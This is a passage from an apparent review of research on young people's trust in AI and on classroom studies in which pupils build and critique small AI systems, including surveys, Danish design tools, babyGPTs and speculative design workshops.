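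A second statement, "AI is responsible for the things it says", has a similar problem. Of the children, 40% thought it was true and 32% thought it was false. "Responsible" can mean that the AI produced the words, which is correct, or that it can answer for them as a person or a company would, which is the intended meaning. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) reports that the polling firm tested the questionnaire in interviews with young people beforehand. That should have caught the most confusing wording, but true-or-false answers still don't show whether a child meant "usually" or "always".

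British teenagers sound more careful. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google surveyed more than 6,000 of them, and 77% said they always or often stop to consider whether they can trust what they find online. But the question was about everything online, not AI specifically. Most people would also like to claim this habit, and Google sells AI products. Even if the teenagers answered accurately, they may still reach the wrong conclusion after stopping to think.

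Sometimes the word "trust" comes from the headline rather than the survey. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses research by the Knight Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, in which 48% of high-school pupils who used chatbots said they felt freer to speak to chatbots than to the people in their lives. Werdmuller attributes this to a fear of being judged. A teenager can confide in a chatbot for that reason and still doubt its answers to factual questions.

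### Hopes, worries and fairness

More young people expect good effects from AI than bad ones. When McClain and colleagues asked the teenagers how AI would affect them personally over the next 20 years, 36% expected a positive impact, 15% a negative one, and 32% an equal mix. The teenagers were less optimistic about society, where 31% expected a positive impact and 26% a negative one. In Common Sense Media's survey, which had a younger sample, 52% expected equally good and bad effects on their own lives in the next few years, 26% mostly good ones, and 14% mostly bad ones.

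McClain and colleagues asked teenagers who expected AI to harm society to give their main reason in their own words. About a third (34%) mentioned people relying on AI too much or losing their creativity or ability to think critically. A quarter mentioned jobs, and 13% mentioned misinformation or the difficulty of telling what is real. Only these teenagers were asked, so misinformation was the main worry of roughly 3% of the whole sample, though others might have named it too. A course that deals only with AI's factual errors would miss these teenagers' most common worry, AI's effect on the people who use it.

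Trust also varies with the task. McClain and colleagues asked the teenagers whether today's AI would do each of six tasks better or worse than people who do it for a living. On hiring, 47% said AI would do worse and 15% said better. On medical diagnosis, 38% said worse and 22% said better. Teaching a skill was the only task on which clearly more teenagers said AI would do better (34%) than worse (26%). Between 16% and 25% weren't sure, depending on the task.

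Teenagers are most doubtful about AI when it would judge a person. That might reflect a sense of fairness, but nobody asked for their reasons. One teenager may think that hiring software is unfair to some applicants, and another that a computer can't tell who will be pleasant to work with. The Pew survey doesn't cover whether AI treats some groups worse than others. Black teenagers were more likely than White teenagers to feel very or extremely confident in using chatbots (37% against 23%), but feeling confident with a system doesn't mean that it treats them fairly.

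On this evidence, young people are not mainly too trusting of AI or mainly too fearful of it. They can reasonably think that AI teaches well and hires badly, since it may be better at one than the other. A large minority seem to overrate its accuracy, but the surveys can't show how often that leads them to accept a wrong answer.

### Stated trust and what pupils do

Overtrust would matter most to teachers when students use AI for schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) reports a survey of 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2026, in which 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Among these users, 25% sometimes used an AI answer unchanged, 31% rewrote one to sound like themselves, and 35% fixed or improved one based on what they knew. Altogether, 63% did at least one of these things, but 77% also used AI without getting direct answers, for example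 to suggest ideas or check finished work.

Common Sense Media's press release *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) treats the whole 63% as pupils who offload their thinking, but the full report warns against "a simple story". A pupil who corrects an AI's answer has to judge it first. But the 43% who ask AI whether their finished answers are right are treating it as the authority, even though they may look diligent. If the AI rejects a correct answer, a pupil who trusts it will replace that answer with a wrong one.

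None of these surveys compares how much children say they trust AI with how they handle particular answers. The closest evidence is about children who use AI every day. In the March survey, 27% of them said they would ask a chatbot before anyone else about their health or body, compared with 12% of all children. They were also less likely to say they usually try to solve a question themselves before using AI (65%, compared with 77% of all users). Use and reliance seem to go together, but trust may lead children to use AI more, or using it may build their trust. Both findings also rely on self-reports.

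Small changes in a question can also change the answer greatly. In March, 23% of children said they would ask a chatbot first for help with schoolwork. In the later survey, only 10% of teenagers said they usually turned to AI first when stuck, even though older pupils had been the keenest on chatbots in March. The March survey let children choose a trusted adult, a friend, a chatbot, someone else or no one, while the later one also let teenagers say that they tried to work out the problem themselves (25%) or searched the internet (22%).

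The same two surveys even disagree about what happens at school:

| Topic | March 2026: school or a teacher has communicated about it this school year (ages 13–15 / 16–17) | April–May 2026: a teacher has ever discussed it in class (ages 13–17) |
|---|---|---|
| When to use AI for schoolwork | 86% / 78% | 44% |
| How to use AI safely | 60% / 64% | 30% |
| How to tell if AI's information is accurate | 58% / 58% | 26% |

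The later question asked about any time in the past, so its figures should be higher, but they are about half as high. One reason may be that an email or an assembly counts as communication from a school but not as a discussion in class. Another may be that the later survey asked teenagers to tick items on a list, and people skip items on lists. Teenagers' reports of how carefully they check AI's answers are probably no more reliable than their reports of what a teacher told them. In both surveys, many of the young people had already had some teaching about AI, so the results don't show what pupils believe without any.

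To measure overtrust, a researcher needs to know how often a pupil relies on AI and how often the AI is right. Suppose two pupils each get 20 answers from a chatbot, five of them wrong. The first says she trusts AI a great deal, but she looks up anything that seems odd and catches four of the five mistakes. The second says she hardly trusts it, but she copies all 20 answers because her homework is due. A researcher who relied on a survey would wrongly identify the first pupil as the one who overtrusts AI.

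Surveys of children also depend on their parents. McClain and colleagues reached the teenagers through a parent, and the parent didn't agree to let the researchers contact the teenager in 449 of the 2,067 eligible households. The response rate was 1.2%, counting everyone who declined at an earlier stage or dropped out. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population on age, income, race and similar measures, but weighting can't fully correct for families that dislike surveys or watch their children's internet use closely. Asking the parents instead would be worse, because only 51% of them said their teenager used chatbots, 13 points below the teenagers' own figure, and 28% weren't sure.

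### How children explain AI's mistakes

Watching children use AI gives a better idea of how they reason about it, but only for a few children at a time. In *Exploring Machine Teaching with Children*, Dwivedi, Gandhi and colleagues (2021) observed 14 children aged 7 to 13 in the United States in 2018 and 2019. The children trained image classifiers in Google's free Teachable Machine by showing a webcam origami shapes they had folded or chosen, then swapped with a partner and tested each other's classifiers. The screen showed a confidence score for each category, which measured how strongly the picture matched it. The children used these scores to judge whether the system was confused, rather than simply accepting its label.

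But a confidence score can mislead. The tool turned each picture into a list of numbers and chose the category whose training pictures had the most similar numbers. If a child had trained it on a paper boat, a crane and a frog and then held up a shoe, it could only label the shoe a boat, a crane or a frog, possibly with a high score. A child who takes a high score as proof now trusts the score the way she used to trust the answer.

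The children belonged to a university design team and were used to testing new technology, so other children might be less critical. Adults can be uncritical too. Dwivedi and colleagues cite earlier research in which adults without training in machine learning trusted the models they had built more than experts did, and some of these adults believed that the machine could reason.

Spruha Satavlekar, Sridhar Iyer and Shitanshu Mishra observed pupils who had much less experience with computers. Their paper in the collection by Sharma and colleagues concerns children from low- and middle-income families in Indian cities. These children usually share a parent's or relative's phone, and their computing lessons cover little more than basic Windows tasks. The researchers set up a space called AuthentiCT, where middle-school pupils could try out voice assistants and smart light bulbs with little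 adult intervention. Satavlekar had already studied how such devices might help beginners learn computational thinking. *Programming-RIO*, by Satavlekar, Mishira and Raina, looks at tools such as Alexa Routines, which let people set "if this happens, do that" rules for objects around them.

In AuthentiCT, one group of pupils had soft voices, which the assistant couldn't pick out from the noise in the room. They tried other approaches and found they could type their commands and save them as routines. A second group spoke up, but the assistant still didn't respond. These pupils wrote sentences in English on notepads, reworded them and practised the pronunciation. When someone asked why, one replied, "Because Alexa is USA, right?" A third group noticed that the assistant responded to commands from other groups, and realized it was listening all the time.

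Satavlekar and her co-authors see the second group's remark as critical questioning, a recognition that the technology may not have been designed for people like them. The hypothesis is a good one, because speech recognition often works less well for accents that are rare in its training data. But the noise that caused the first group's difficulty could also have caused the second's, and Amazon has offered a version of Alexa for Indian English since 2017. The pupils could have tested their idea by playing a recording of an American saying the same sentence at the same volume.

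Instead, they worked on their own English. The pupil's remark contains the beginnings of an idea about fairness, that a product may work best for the people its makers had in mind. But the pupil didn't say that this was unfair or that the company should fix it, and may have thought the problem was the group's accent.

The researchers chose the three cases to illustrate a framework they had already developed, and they were still analysing the study when they wrote the paper. They don't say how many pupils took part or how many had no such insights. So the cases show that pupils can have these insights without a lesson on bias or privacy, but not that most do.

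The third group correctly worked out from the voice assistant's behaviour that it was listening. Its microphone has to stay on to detect a wake word, such as "Alexa". Normally the device starts sending sound to the company only after it detects that word. The pupils could not tell from its behaviour what it recorded or who could hear the recordings.

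## Classroom design studies: pupils build small AI systems

In classroom design studies, pupils build a small AI system themselves, so they choose its data, see it fail and try to repair it. Pupils who only test a voice assistant have to guess at what happens inside it. Much of this work comes from Aarhus University in Denmark, where Magnus Høholt Kaspersen and Karl-Emil Bilstrup designed a series of teaching tools together. *AI Education that Matters* (Kaspersen, 2023) describes the whole series and reprints the main papers.

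The method is called research through design. Researchers build a tool based on a guess about how to teach something, try it in a class, and analyse what pupils say and make. They then keep the features that worked and design the next tool to address a problem that the last one exposed. The changes from one tool to the next are part of the result, because researchers learn from them which design choices matter.

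The method suits a subject for which nobody yet knows what a good lesson looks like. But the same few people design the tool, teach with it, and take and interpret the notes. The method also fits awkwardly with the ideals of participatory design. Kaspersen kept control of his designs and admits that the participants were only sometimes on equal terms with him. Teachers advised him, and in one project they planned the lessons with the researchers over four months. Pupils mostly tried out what others had made.

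### Predicting how people vote

For the first tool, VotestratesML, the researchers worked with two social studies classes of 30 and 31 students, aged 17 to 20, at a Danish high school. Each class had three 90-minute sessions over about four months. In the first session, students built models in a programming notebook with sliders and menus, so they didn't have to write code. This approach failed because many of them gave up before they had really tried it, with remarks such as "I'm not very good at math".

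The researchers designed the second session to use machine learning for social studies. VotestratesML contains answers from a survey of voters in Denmark's 2015 election. Each group of students chooses what to predict, such as whether a person votes for the Social Democrats, and which facts to base the prediction on, such as age, income, views on the environment or how the person's parents voted. The students then divide the data into a training set and a test set, choose an algorithm and train the model. The groups compete, and a shared screen shows how every group's model scored.

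Students can choose between two algorithms. The simpler one, k-nearest neighbours, finds the k people in the training data whose answers are most similar to a new voter's. If k is five and three of those five voted for the Social Democrats, the model predicts that the new voter will too. The other is a neural network, which passes the data through layers of adjustable weights. The researchers included it partly so that students would find out how hard its predictions are to explain.

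The students' discussions connected politics with machine learning. One group wondered whether it would help to know that a person supports a party, since young people often vote on single issues. Students who played advisers to the Social Democrats discussed whether a party can still have a coherent programme if it aims a separate message at each kind of voter. One student objected that the whole method depends on generalising about people. Another said that machines "only look at what we ask them to look at".

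Competition made the students work hard, but it also made them rush past odd results, because they wanted another try at beating the leaders. Many also misunderstood the data. When a model contradicted their expectations, most blamed the data instead of reconsidering their expectations. In the third session they had to predict how the researchers would vote. The model could only show how people with similar answers had tended to vote, but some students asked the researchers what they cared about, as if the model described those particular people. The researchers blame their own design, which offered the data through menus and hid the individual voters.

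The students' interest clearly grew after the first session. This supports starting from a subject they already like, but it doesn't prove that the change of subject caused the increase. The screen and the competition changed at the same time, and the students had already had one lesson on machine learning.

### A metal box, paper cards and a quiz

The researchers next built the Machine Learning Machine to make data harder to ignore. Pupils draw two kinds of doodle on paper, such as cats and houses, and feed them into a large metal box that trains a classifier. They then carry a 3D-printed object, which represents the model, to a second device that tests the model on new drawings. If the results are poor, they go back and draw more. The process is deliberately slow to give pupils time to talk.

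Two adolescents took part in the pilot study, and about 30 students used the machine in later, unpublished sessions. The pilot pair came up with explanations for how their drawings affected the results and found ways to test them. However, they mistakenly thought the printed object was a memory card that carried photographs of their drawings from one box to the other. They didn't discuss ethics. Kaspersen suggests prompting such a discussion by drawing each category in a different colour of ink. The model might then sort by colour and classify a house drawn in the cats' colour as a cat. He didn't try this with pupils.

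The card-based ethics workshop for high-school students needs no computer. Students hear a short introduction to machine learning and then design an app for other teenagers. They get cards with examples of data they might use, such as whom people talk to and for how long, or when they are at home and how much television they watch. The students choose an idea and describe its machine-learning part on a template. They then take a card with ethical questions, such as whether people know the system collects data about them, and revise the design. Bilstrup and his co-authors argue for their pragmatic approach using the trade-offs in one design from this workshop, the system for helping lonely classmates.

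Defending their own designs kept the students' discussion specific, but some lacked the knowledge to take it far. One group considered who would be responsible if its app recommended an exercise that injured somebody, and decided to hire professional testers. But even if testers approved every exercise, the app might still recommend deep squats to someone with a bad knee. Kaspersen takes this as a sign that students need to understand machine learning better to reason well about its harms.

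A five-day course for a Danish eighth-grade class combined technical and personal questions. For homework, the pupils took an online quiz that promised to reveal something about their personality. Its questions included how far they travelled to school and how important making a lot of money was to them. In class, the researchers admitted that the quiz had been a trick to collect the pupils' data. The pupils then rated each question by how willing they were to share their answer and how much it might be worth to others.

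After that, the pupils served as data points themselves. They stood in a coordinate system on the floor, arranged by height along one axis and by how much of the day they spent on sedentary activities along the other. To predict a classmate's favourite sport, they asked the two, four or six people standing closest, which is k-nearest neighbours without a computer. The predictions weren't very good, but the exercise showed how height can partly stand in for gender, even when nobody has recorded gender. Finally, the pupils built models to decide which children an imaginary private school should admit.

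### Gestures, and what an average can hide

The last tool in the researchers' series, ml-machine.org (called ML-machine in section one), runs in a web browser and uses the micro:bit, a pocket-sized programmable circuit board. Many Danish schools already have micro:bits, whereas few schools could buy a pair of custom-built metal boxes. Pupils record a movement with the board's accelerometer, which measures acceleration in three directions. They label the recordings, train a model and test it immediately. When the model recognises a movement, it can make a second micro:bit light up, play a sound or run a small motor. Pupils who used the tool to improve everyday objects discovered for themselves that the sensor's position matters.

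An invented example shows what else they could discover. Suppose that a class trains a wristband to tell a throw, a stir and a wave apart. Then 100 people from other classes each try one gesture, and the wristband gets 91 of them right. The class is satisfied until a left-handed girl complains that it hardly ever works for her. So the pupils go back to the testers, ask which hand they used, and count again:

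| Testers | Correct | Tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-handed | 87 | 90 | 97% |
| Left-handed | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Everyone | 91 | 100 | 91% |

The overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

overall accuracy = (0.90 × 97%) + (0.10 × 40%) ≈ 91%

Right-handed people count nine times as much as left-handed people in this sum. Even if the wristband had failed for every left-handed tester, it would still have scored 87%.

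The cause is probably in the training data. A left-handed throw is roughly the mirror image of a right-handed one, so the sideways acceleration points the other way. If only right-handed pupils made the recordings, the model had no examples of that pattern. The class can check this by comparing graphs of a left-handed and a right-handed throw, or by adding left-handed recordings, retraining the model and testing it on new people.

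With only ten left-handed testers, the wristband's true accuracy for left-handed people could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, by the usual statistical estimate. Even 74% is far below 97%, so the gap is almost certainly real, but the class doesn't know how big it is. A typical class has only two or three left-handed pupils, so it would have to find more testers elsewhere. Asking one left-handed girl to throw 20 times would mostly show how well the wristband works for her.

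Suppose the retrained model gets 82 of 90 right-handed testers and eight of ten left-handed ones right. Accuracy for left-handed people has doubled to 80%, but overall accuracy has dropped from 91% to 90%. The first model would win a contest for the highest score, like the one in VotestratesML. The class has to decide whether it is fair to fail five more right-handed people to serve four more left-handed ones. Hardly anyone will mind either way if the wristband switches on a lamp. But if a frail person uses it to call for help, 40% accuracy for left-handed people is unacceptable, and 80% probably is too.

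The pupils could also train a separate model for each hand, but then users would have to specify which hand they use. Another option is to choose gestures that look much the same with either hand. Printing "for right-handed people only" on the packaging would be honest but would exclude a tenth of the users. Requiring equal accuracy for both groups isn't enough by itself, because the class could meet that requirement by making the wristband less accurate for right-handed people.

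Pupils also need to think of the right groups to compare. This class compared left- and right-handed people because a girl complained, but nobody wrote down which testers had a tremor or used a wheelchair. Pupils find more of these gaps if they let others try to make their models fail. Researchers have since developed this practice into a method of auditing AI.

Studies of other tools suggest that testing alone seldom leads pupils to questions of fairness. In Dwivedi and colleagues' study of Teachable Machine, for example, the children were good at spotting when a classifier seemed confused. Kaspersen and his co-authors discuss two more tools in a paper that he reprints. High-school students who modelled their own athletic moves with AlpacaML cared more about how well the model performed than about whether it truly captured the move. About half of the children aged 10 to 13 who trained a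 gesture system called Gest could afterwards name a situation where machine learning would be inappropriate, for reasons such as privacy or safety.

Finnish researchers have also focused on how children reason about data. According to *Building babyGPTs* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai, 2025), Henriikka Vartiainen and her colleagues argue that training models fosters "data-driven reasoning". A child who reasons this way explains a system's behaviour by the choices somebody made about its data. The left-handed girl's classmates do this if they ask who made the recordings, but not if they conclude that the wristband is stupid or that she throws badly.

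### Six principles and a framework

Kaspersen admits that gestures allow only a "skin-deep" discussion of AI's effects on society. A teacher needs skill to lead pupils from a wristband that fails left-handed people to bank software that turns down good borrowers. The voter models raise political questions immediately, but they use survey answers, which pupils can't physically handle.

He treats this as one of several tensions between six design principles:

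- Give pupils something tangible.
- Make it easy to start.
- Connect the work to what they care about.
- Teach the technical basics.
- Put critical questions at the centre.
- Build tools that many schools can use.

No single tool can do all six equally well. The metal boxes were the most tangible design and the hardest to spread to other schools. A lesson with a lot of technical detail leaves less time for critical discussion and bores pupils who don't see why it concerns them. Kaspersen therefore recommends choosing tools that make up for one another's weaknesses.

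He worked out the principles afterwards by looking at which features lasted from one tool to the next. This is a reasonable way to summarize experience, but it doesn't show that pupils learned more with those features than without them. Designers keep features for many reasons, such as low cost or personal preference.

Kaspersen also proposes a teaching framework called CEML, short for Computational Empowerment for Machine Learning Education. It adds to the six-step design process that Iversen and colleagues developed around digital fabrication, in which pupils can usually see how their object works. They can't see how a trained model works, so Kaspersen puts a layer of technical knowledge underneath the six steps. Applied to the wristband, it might look like this:

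| Kind of knowledge | What Kaspersen includes | A question about the wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Data, models, output | If the screen shows "throw, 80%", what does the number mean? |
| Practices | Formulating the problem, gathering and representing data, training, evaluation | Who made the recordings, and who tested the result? |
| Perspectives | Human decisions, the value of data, fairness, transparency, accountability | Who has to fix it for left-handed people? |

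Pupils would draw on this knowledge throughout a project. In the field study they would ask whose movements to record, and at the argumentation stage they would defend the wristband with results for each group. Kaspersen wants 12-year-olds to know that somebody chose the formula that measures a model's errors during training, and that a different choice could have made the system fairer or less fair. He doesn't expect them to choose the formula themselves.

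When he finished the dissertation, nobody had yet tried CEML as a whole in a classroom. Its central claim is that technical knowledge leads to better ethical discussion. The group with the exercise app illustrates this well, but the researchers never compared pupils who had learned the technical basics with pupils who hadn't.

### Language models that pupils can build

All these tools sort things into categories or make predictions. Since ChatGPT arrived, researchers have also wanted pupils to build systems that generate text. Datafy applies the Danish approach to music recommenders like those in streaming apps, and the Engine Room (*Maskinrummet* in Danish) applies it to text generation. Pupils using the Engine Room make and edit small collections of sentences, change simple settings and see what text comes out.

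Some of its activities use a Markov chain, a model that chooses the next word by looking only at the word or words just before it. Pupils can build one with a pencil and a die, as in the activities of *LLMs Unplugged* (2026), a free set of teaching materials that uses children's books as training text. Take these three sentences:

- The dog sees the cat.
- The cat sees the dog.
- The dog wants the ball.

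The word "the" occurs six times in the training sentences. A pupil tallies the words that follow it and gets "dog" three times, "cat" twice and "ball" once. To write a new sentence, she starts with "the" and rolls a die. One, two or three gives "dog", four or five gives "cat", and six gives "ball". Then she looks up what followed that word and rolls again. She might end up with "The cat sees the ball", which isn't among the training sentences. Once she has her tallies, she can throw the sentences away, because the model uses only the tallies.

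She can also change how adventurous the model is. The setting for this is called temperature, and it works by raising each word's probability to the power of 1/T and then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%:

| Temperature (T) | "dog" | "cat" | "ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 42% | 34% | 24% |

At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks common words, and the text gets repetitive. Raising the temperature makes rare words more likely, and the text soon turns strange.

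Danish teachers have used the Engine Room in lessons on their pupils' first language. In the collection by Sharma and colleagues, Bilstrup, Connelly and Dybboe say that the tool helped students think critically about how people and computers make sense of literature. Such lessons don't take time from other subjects, since pupils already compare texts in these classes.

### The babyGPTs

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania had teenagers create "babyGPTs", extremely small neural networks of the same general type as the models behind ChatGPT. BabyGPTs train on tokens (words or pieces of words) and take many earlier tokens into account.

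In the first study, 35 ninth graders at an American public school took part for 90 minutes a day over five days. All had taken programming lessons for at least a year. Morales-Navarro and colleagues analysed one team of three, which they chose because its records were the most complete. The team wanted a model that would write Marvel screenplays, so they collected scripts of their favourite films until they had 80,050 tokens. The school had blocked pupils from using the program needed for training, so a researcher trained the models overnight.

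The team disagreed about using the scripts. One member said copyright prohibited it. Another thought the characters' creators should get some credit. A third imagined selling a brilliant script by the model back to Marvel. They used the scripts anyway. The results made them laugh, especially the line "He was a radiation", and one of them said it read as if somebody drunk had tried to write a script. They noticed that nobody could tell who was speaking and that the story had no direction.

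The second study, *Building to Understand* (Morales-Navarro, Noh and colleagues, 2026), had 16 participants aged 14 and 15 in an after-school programme at a science centre. Over five days they built seven models, including a recipe generator, a graduation-speech writer and one that mixed the children's series *Bluey* with horror films. This time, the teenagers saw their first results on the fourth day, improved the data and got a retrained model on the fifth. They also answered questions on ethics cards adapted from the Danish workshop, and learned that training one model had used about as much electricity as a full laptop battery holds.

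Several pupils made deliberate choices about what the data should include. A girl from a Nigerian American family looked for recipes for puff-puff, a kind of fried dough, so that the recipe generator would include them, and her teammate added Dominican dishes. Most of the repairs were more ordinary, such as deleting swear words, web links and stray symbols, and two boys complained about how tedious this was. Their complaints may be valuable, because people who use a finished chatbot never see the work of preparing its data.

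The researchers found ten technical and ten ethical "pieces" of understanding in 26 hours of video and screen recordings. They call them pieces because a beginner's ideas often don't form one consistent theory, and different situations bring out different ideas. For instance, one boy asked the lyrics team what would happen if somebody sued them for using other people's songs. A few minutes later he said that his own team's recipes came from the internet, so anyone could use them. A designer of the graduation-speech model said that users were responsible for adapting its speeches, but also that the designers were responsible for its bad decisions because they had supplied the data.

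Pupils' remarks can be hard to interpret. When classmates questioned the *Transformers* team about copyright, one member replied that the toy company Hasbro had licensed them to do whatever they wanted. The researchers take this as a sign that he understood the need for permission, but it could equally have been a joke to end the argument.

### Do the lessons carry over to a real chatbot?

Schools teach toy models to help pupils understand commercial systems, but there is little direct evidence that this works. After the exercise on the classroom floor, some Danish eighth graders worked out that YouTube might recommend videos based on what similar people watch. Others didn't make the connection, and the discussion needed a lot of adult help. Kaspersen and his colleagues also mention that children who had used Gest could apply what they had learned to other situations.

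Some lessons from these projects should carry over to commercial AI. A commercial chatbot also depends on training data that people chose. It also picks each token partly by chance, so it can give two different answers to the same question. The most useful lesson may be to ask for results by group. A pupil who has seen that an average of 91% can include a group at 40% can ask for group results for a company's speech recognition or the software that marks her essays.

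*LLMs Unplugged* mainly aims for students to understand that ChatGPT and a model made by hand "work the same way". Both do produce text one piece at a time, but this similarity poorly explains much of what pupils will notice about a chatbot. Companies train their chatbots further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, and then add instructions that users don't see. A pupil can't learn why a chatbot flatters her or refuses her question from a tally of which words follow which. Somebody decided how it should behave, or rewarded behaviour that had this effect. Computational empowerment is meant to get pupils to question such decisions, but a toy model built from tallies doesn't contain them.

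Classroom models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Morales-Navarro, Noh and Kafai put the training data of GPT-4, a 2023 model, at more than a trillion tokens, over 12 million times as many as the Marvel team had. A babyGPT's mistakes, such as "He was a radiation", are obvious and funny. Spotting them doesn't prepare a pupil for a modern chatbot, which can write a coherent screenplay and whose factual errors usually read as smoothly as the correct sentences around them. Pupils may well apply what they learn from small models to commercial AI, but sometimes wrongly. For example, one of the *Transformers* designers expected screenplay generators only to repeat the style of old films. This is a fair description of a model trained on a handful of scripts, but he was talking about screenplay generators in general.

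Pupils using several of the tools assumed that the model kept its training data. The pair with the metal boxes thought that the model stored their drawings, and some of the teenagers at the science centre thought that a language model searches its training data for an answer. Teaching tools may encourage this mistake. K-nearest neighbours, which the Danish researchers used twice, does keep its training examples and search them, whereas a neural network keeps only its weights, although it can memorise some passages. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so a pupil who says "it searches" is partly right, but for a reason that she did not learn from the toy model. A teacher could show the difference by having the class delete the training data and run both kinds of model again. The k-nearest-neighbours model would stop working, but the neural network would still work.

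Pupils also can't fix a commercial system the way they fixed their own. The girl who wanted puff-puff in the recipe generator added a recipe. If a chatbot gets Nigerian cooking wrong, she can correct it in the conversation, complain to the company or use something else. Building a model could give her a realistic idea of what to ask the company for, or it could lead her to expect more control than she will have.

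### What pupils learned, and from what

None of the Danish or Pennsylvanian studies compared pupils who built a system with similar pupils who didn't, so they can't show how much building one contributed to what pupils learned. On the last day at the science centre, a 15-year-old boy correctly explained that an artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias (here, a fixed number) and passes the result to an activation function. But the teenagers had acted out a neuron on the first day, with different people playing the inputs, the weights and the bias, so he could have learned all of this from that exercise without building a language model.

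To find out what building adds, researchers would need a second group that gets the same explanations but spends the time exploring a ready-made model instead, and they would need to test both groups before and after. The teenagers at the science centre sorted cards on the first and last days to show how they thought AI works. But Morales-Navarro and colleagues analysed only the last three days, and they looked for the range of ideas without counting how common each one was. Eleven of the 16 teenagers had taken computing courses or workshops before, so they may have already held some of those ideas when the study began.

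The conditions were also unusually good. Five adults ran the workshop for 16 teenagers who had joined a science programme in their free time. Morales-Navarro told Penn GSE, the university's school of education, that the team doesn't think of it as "a traditional classroom". One teacher with 28 pupils and a single lesson a week would probably cover less and hear fewer of the remarks that make these studies interesting.

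Even without a comparison, the studies can show that something is possible, for example that fifteen-year-olds can assemble a dataset for a language model and argue about their right to use it. They can also reveal unexpected problems, such as the printed model that looked like a memory card. One clear failure is enough reason to change a tool, but a few good remarks don't show that most of a class understood.

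The Danish students enjoyed building AI and talked about it thoughtfully, but they were unwilling to change their own behaviour, even when they understood how social media companies combine and use their data. Kaspersen sums up their attitude as "we don't care about the things we share". He came to think that education alone wouldn't be enough, and that designers would have to build AI systems that people can inspect and challenge while they use them. The students' friends were on those apps, and a pupil who left would have lost touch with them, so their attitude wasn't necessarily ignorance or indifference.

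## Workshops in which young people imagine and criticise AI

Students building a gesture-sensing wristband may spend the whole lesson getting it to work, without asking whether people should wear one. Some researchers therefore run workshops that don't aim at a working product, mostly using speculative design or critical making.

Speculative design means designing things for an imagined world in order to question the real one, rather than to predict the future. The designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby made the method well known. Critical making, a term from Matt Ratto of the University of Toronto, means building a rough device as a way to think about technology and society, and the discussion during the process matters more than the device.

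Suppose a school is considering cameras that take the register. In an ordinary project, pupils would try to make the face recognition more accurate. In speculative design, they might write the school rules for 2060, when cameras have watched every lesson for 30 years. In critical making, they would build a crude version with a webcam and decide how long someone can be out of sight before counting as absent. This technical choice affects pupils, since a short limit could mark a girl absent for going to the toilet.

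Making things doesn't automatically lead to such questions. Murai, Antle and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating critical reflection in online distributed maker workshops*, mention what the education researcher Paulo Blikstein calls "keychain syndrome". Machines such as laser cutters produce impressive objects with so little effort that children keep making simple ones and refuse to try anything harder.

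### Children's futures in India, Finland and the United States

In *Promoting Criticality through Design Futuring with Young Children*, Sharma, Howell and colleagues (2024) analysed four workshops with 73 children, nearly all aged 10 to 12. "Design futuring" covers speculative design and related methods.

- In New Delhi, 31 pupils at a government school spent three hours programming a small humanoid robot, drawing future robots and discussing them.
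- In Finland, 15 children at a two-day holiday workshop trained a classifier to tell chihuahuas from blueberry muffins, then designed AI teachers and friends.
- At a Finnish school, 22 pupils used nine 45-minute sessions to invent technology against bullying and act out how it would work.
- In the southern United States, five children made puppets that argued about a big change to their school, using scripts that ChatGPT drafted and the children could edit.

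The researchers looked for common themes in the drawings, models, performances, recorded discussions and their own notes. Many of the children's ideas dealt with problems they knew. Pupils in Delhi wanted a robot to explain assignments when their teacher was away, and teacher absence is a known problem in Indian government schools. An American group imagined brain chips that would give every child maths and reading skills, and hoped this would also reduce homelessness. A child from another group pointed out that poor families probably couldn't afford the chips.

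The children also thought of many ways their inventions could go wrong. An anti-bullying device might give electric shocks to innocent people. A robot that walked the family dog might get run over, or the dog might come to prefer the robot. Children in Delhi and Finland warned against leaving too much to machines.

Participants in Delhi agreed that a machine can't be responsible for its own mistakes, but not on whether its owner, its designer or the company should be. In Common Sense Media's survey, many children did hold AI responsible for what it says. The difference may be due to wording, since the survey's question was vaguer, while facilitators in Delhi asked who was responsible for the damage and had to fix it, which a robot is hard to imagine doing.

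The researchers sometimes interpret the children's ideas generously. They count robots that do housework as a form of empowerment, though some of the children may just want to avoid chores. They also count a Finnish group's robot that "stamps" everyone at the school door to make them more empathetic. Nobody can enter without a stamp. People would ask about consent if a company proposed this, and a workshop on criticising technology could have raised the same question.

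The study is also a poor basis for comparing countries, because the five American children account for about 211 of the roughly 365 minutes of recordings from the four places. It does show that children of this age can discuss harm and responsibility in concrete terms when adults ask them to.

### Imagined cities and other stories

In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Kenny, Antle and colleagues (2025) ran a two-hour workshop with six teenagers aged 14 to 17. The teenagers redesigned the infrastructure of future cities and placed AI in societies unlike their own. This method, called worldbuilding, starts with how people live and then turns to their machines. In a city without private cars, for example, a traffic system would have few jams to clear, so its designers might care most about giving older people enough time to cross the road.

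Pupils can examine such a system at three scales: its effect on the old man, its effect on residents of a street that gets all the diverted buses, and the whole city's dependence on one company for its signals. Kenny and colleagues report that the teenagers treated AI as part of a wider social system and expressed competing views about how people build it and whom it affects. They call the workshop a proof of concept, and a two-hour session with six people could not show much more than that.

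Other researchers start with stories. In *Scaffolding Children's critical reflection on intelligent technologies*, Malinverni, Schaper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier work on speculative fiction, which is set in a world that differs from ours in some important way, and re-examined their own practice in three settings. They identified opportunities and challenges for people who design teaching materials, but didn't measure what children learned.

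Schaper had earlier asked children to imagine a robot president. Even pupils who know little about machine learning can question a story like this, for example by asking who programmed the president and how voters would remove it. But a robot president has a will of its own, whereas the software that screens job applicants is more like a spreadsheet. *In the Black Mirror* (Lee, Gobir and colleagues, 2022) reports that 77% of the young people surveyed got most of their information about AI from popular culture, such as films and video games, so another fictional robot could strengthen the picture they already have.

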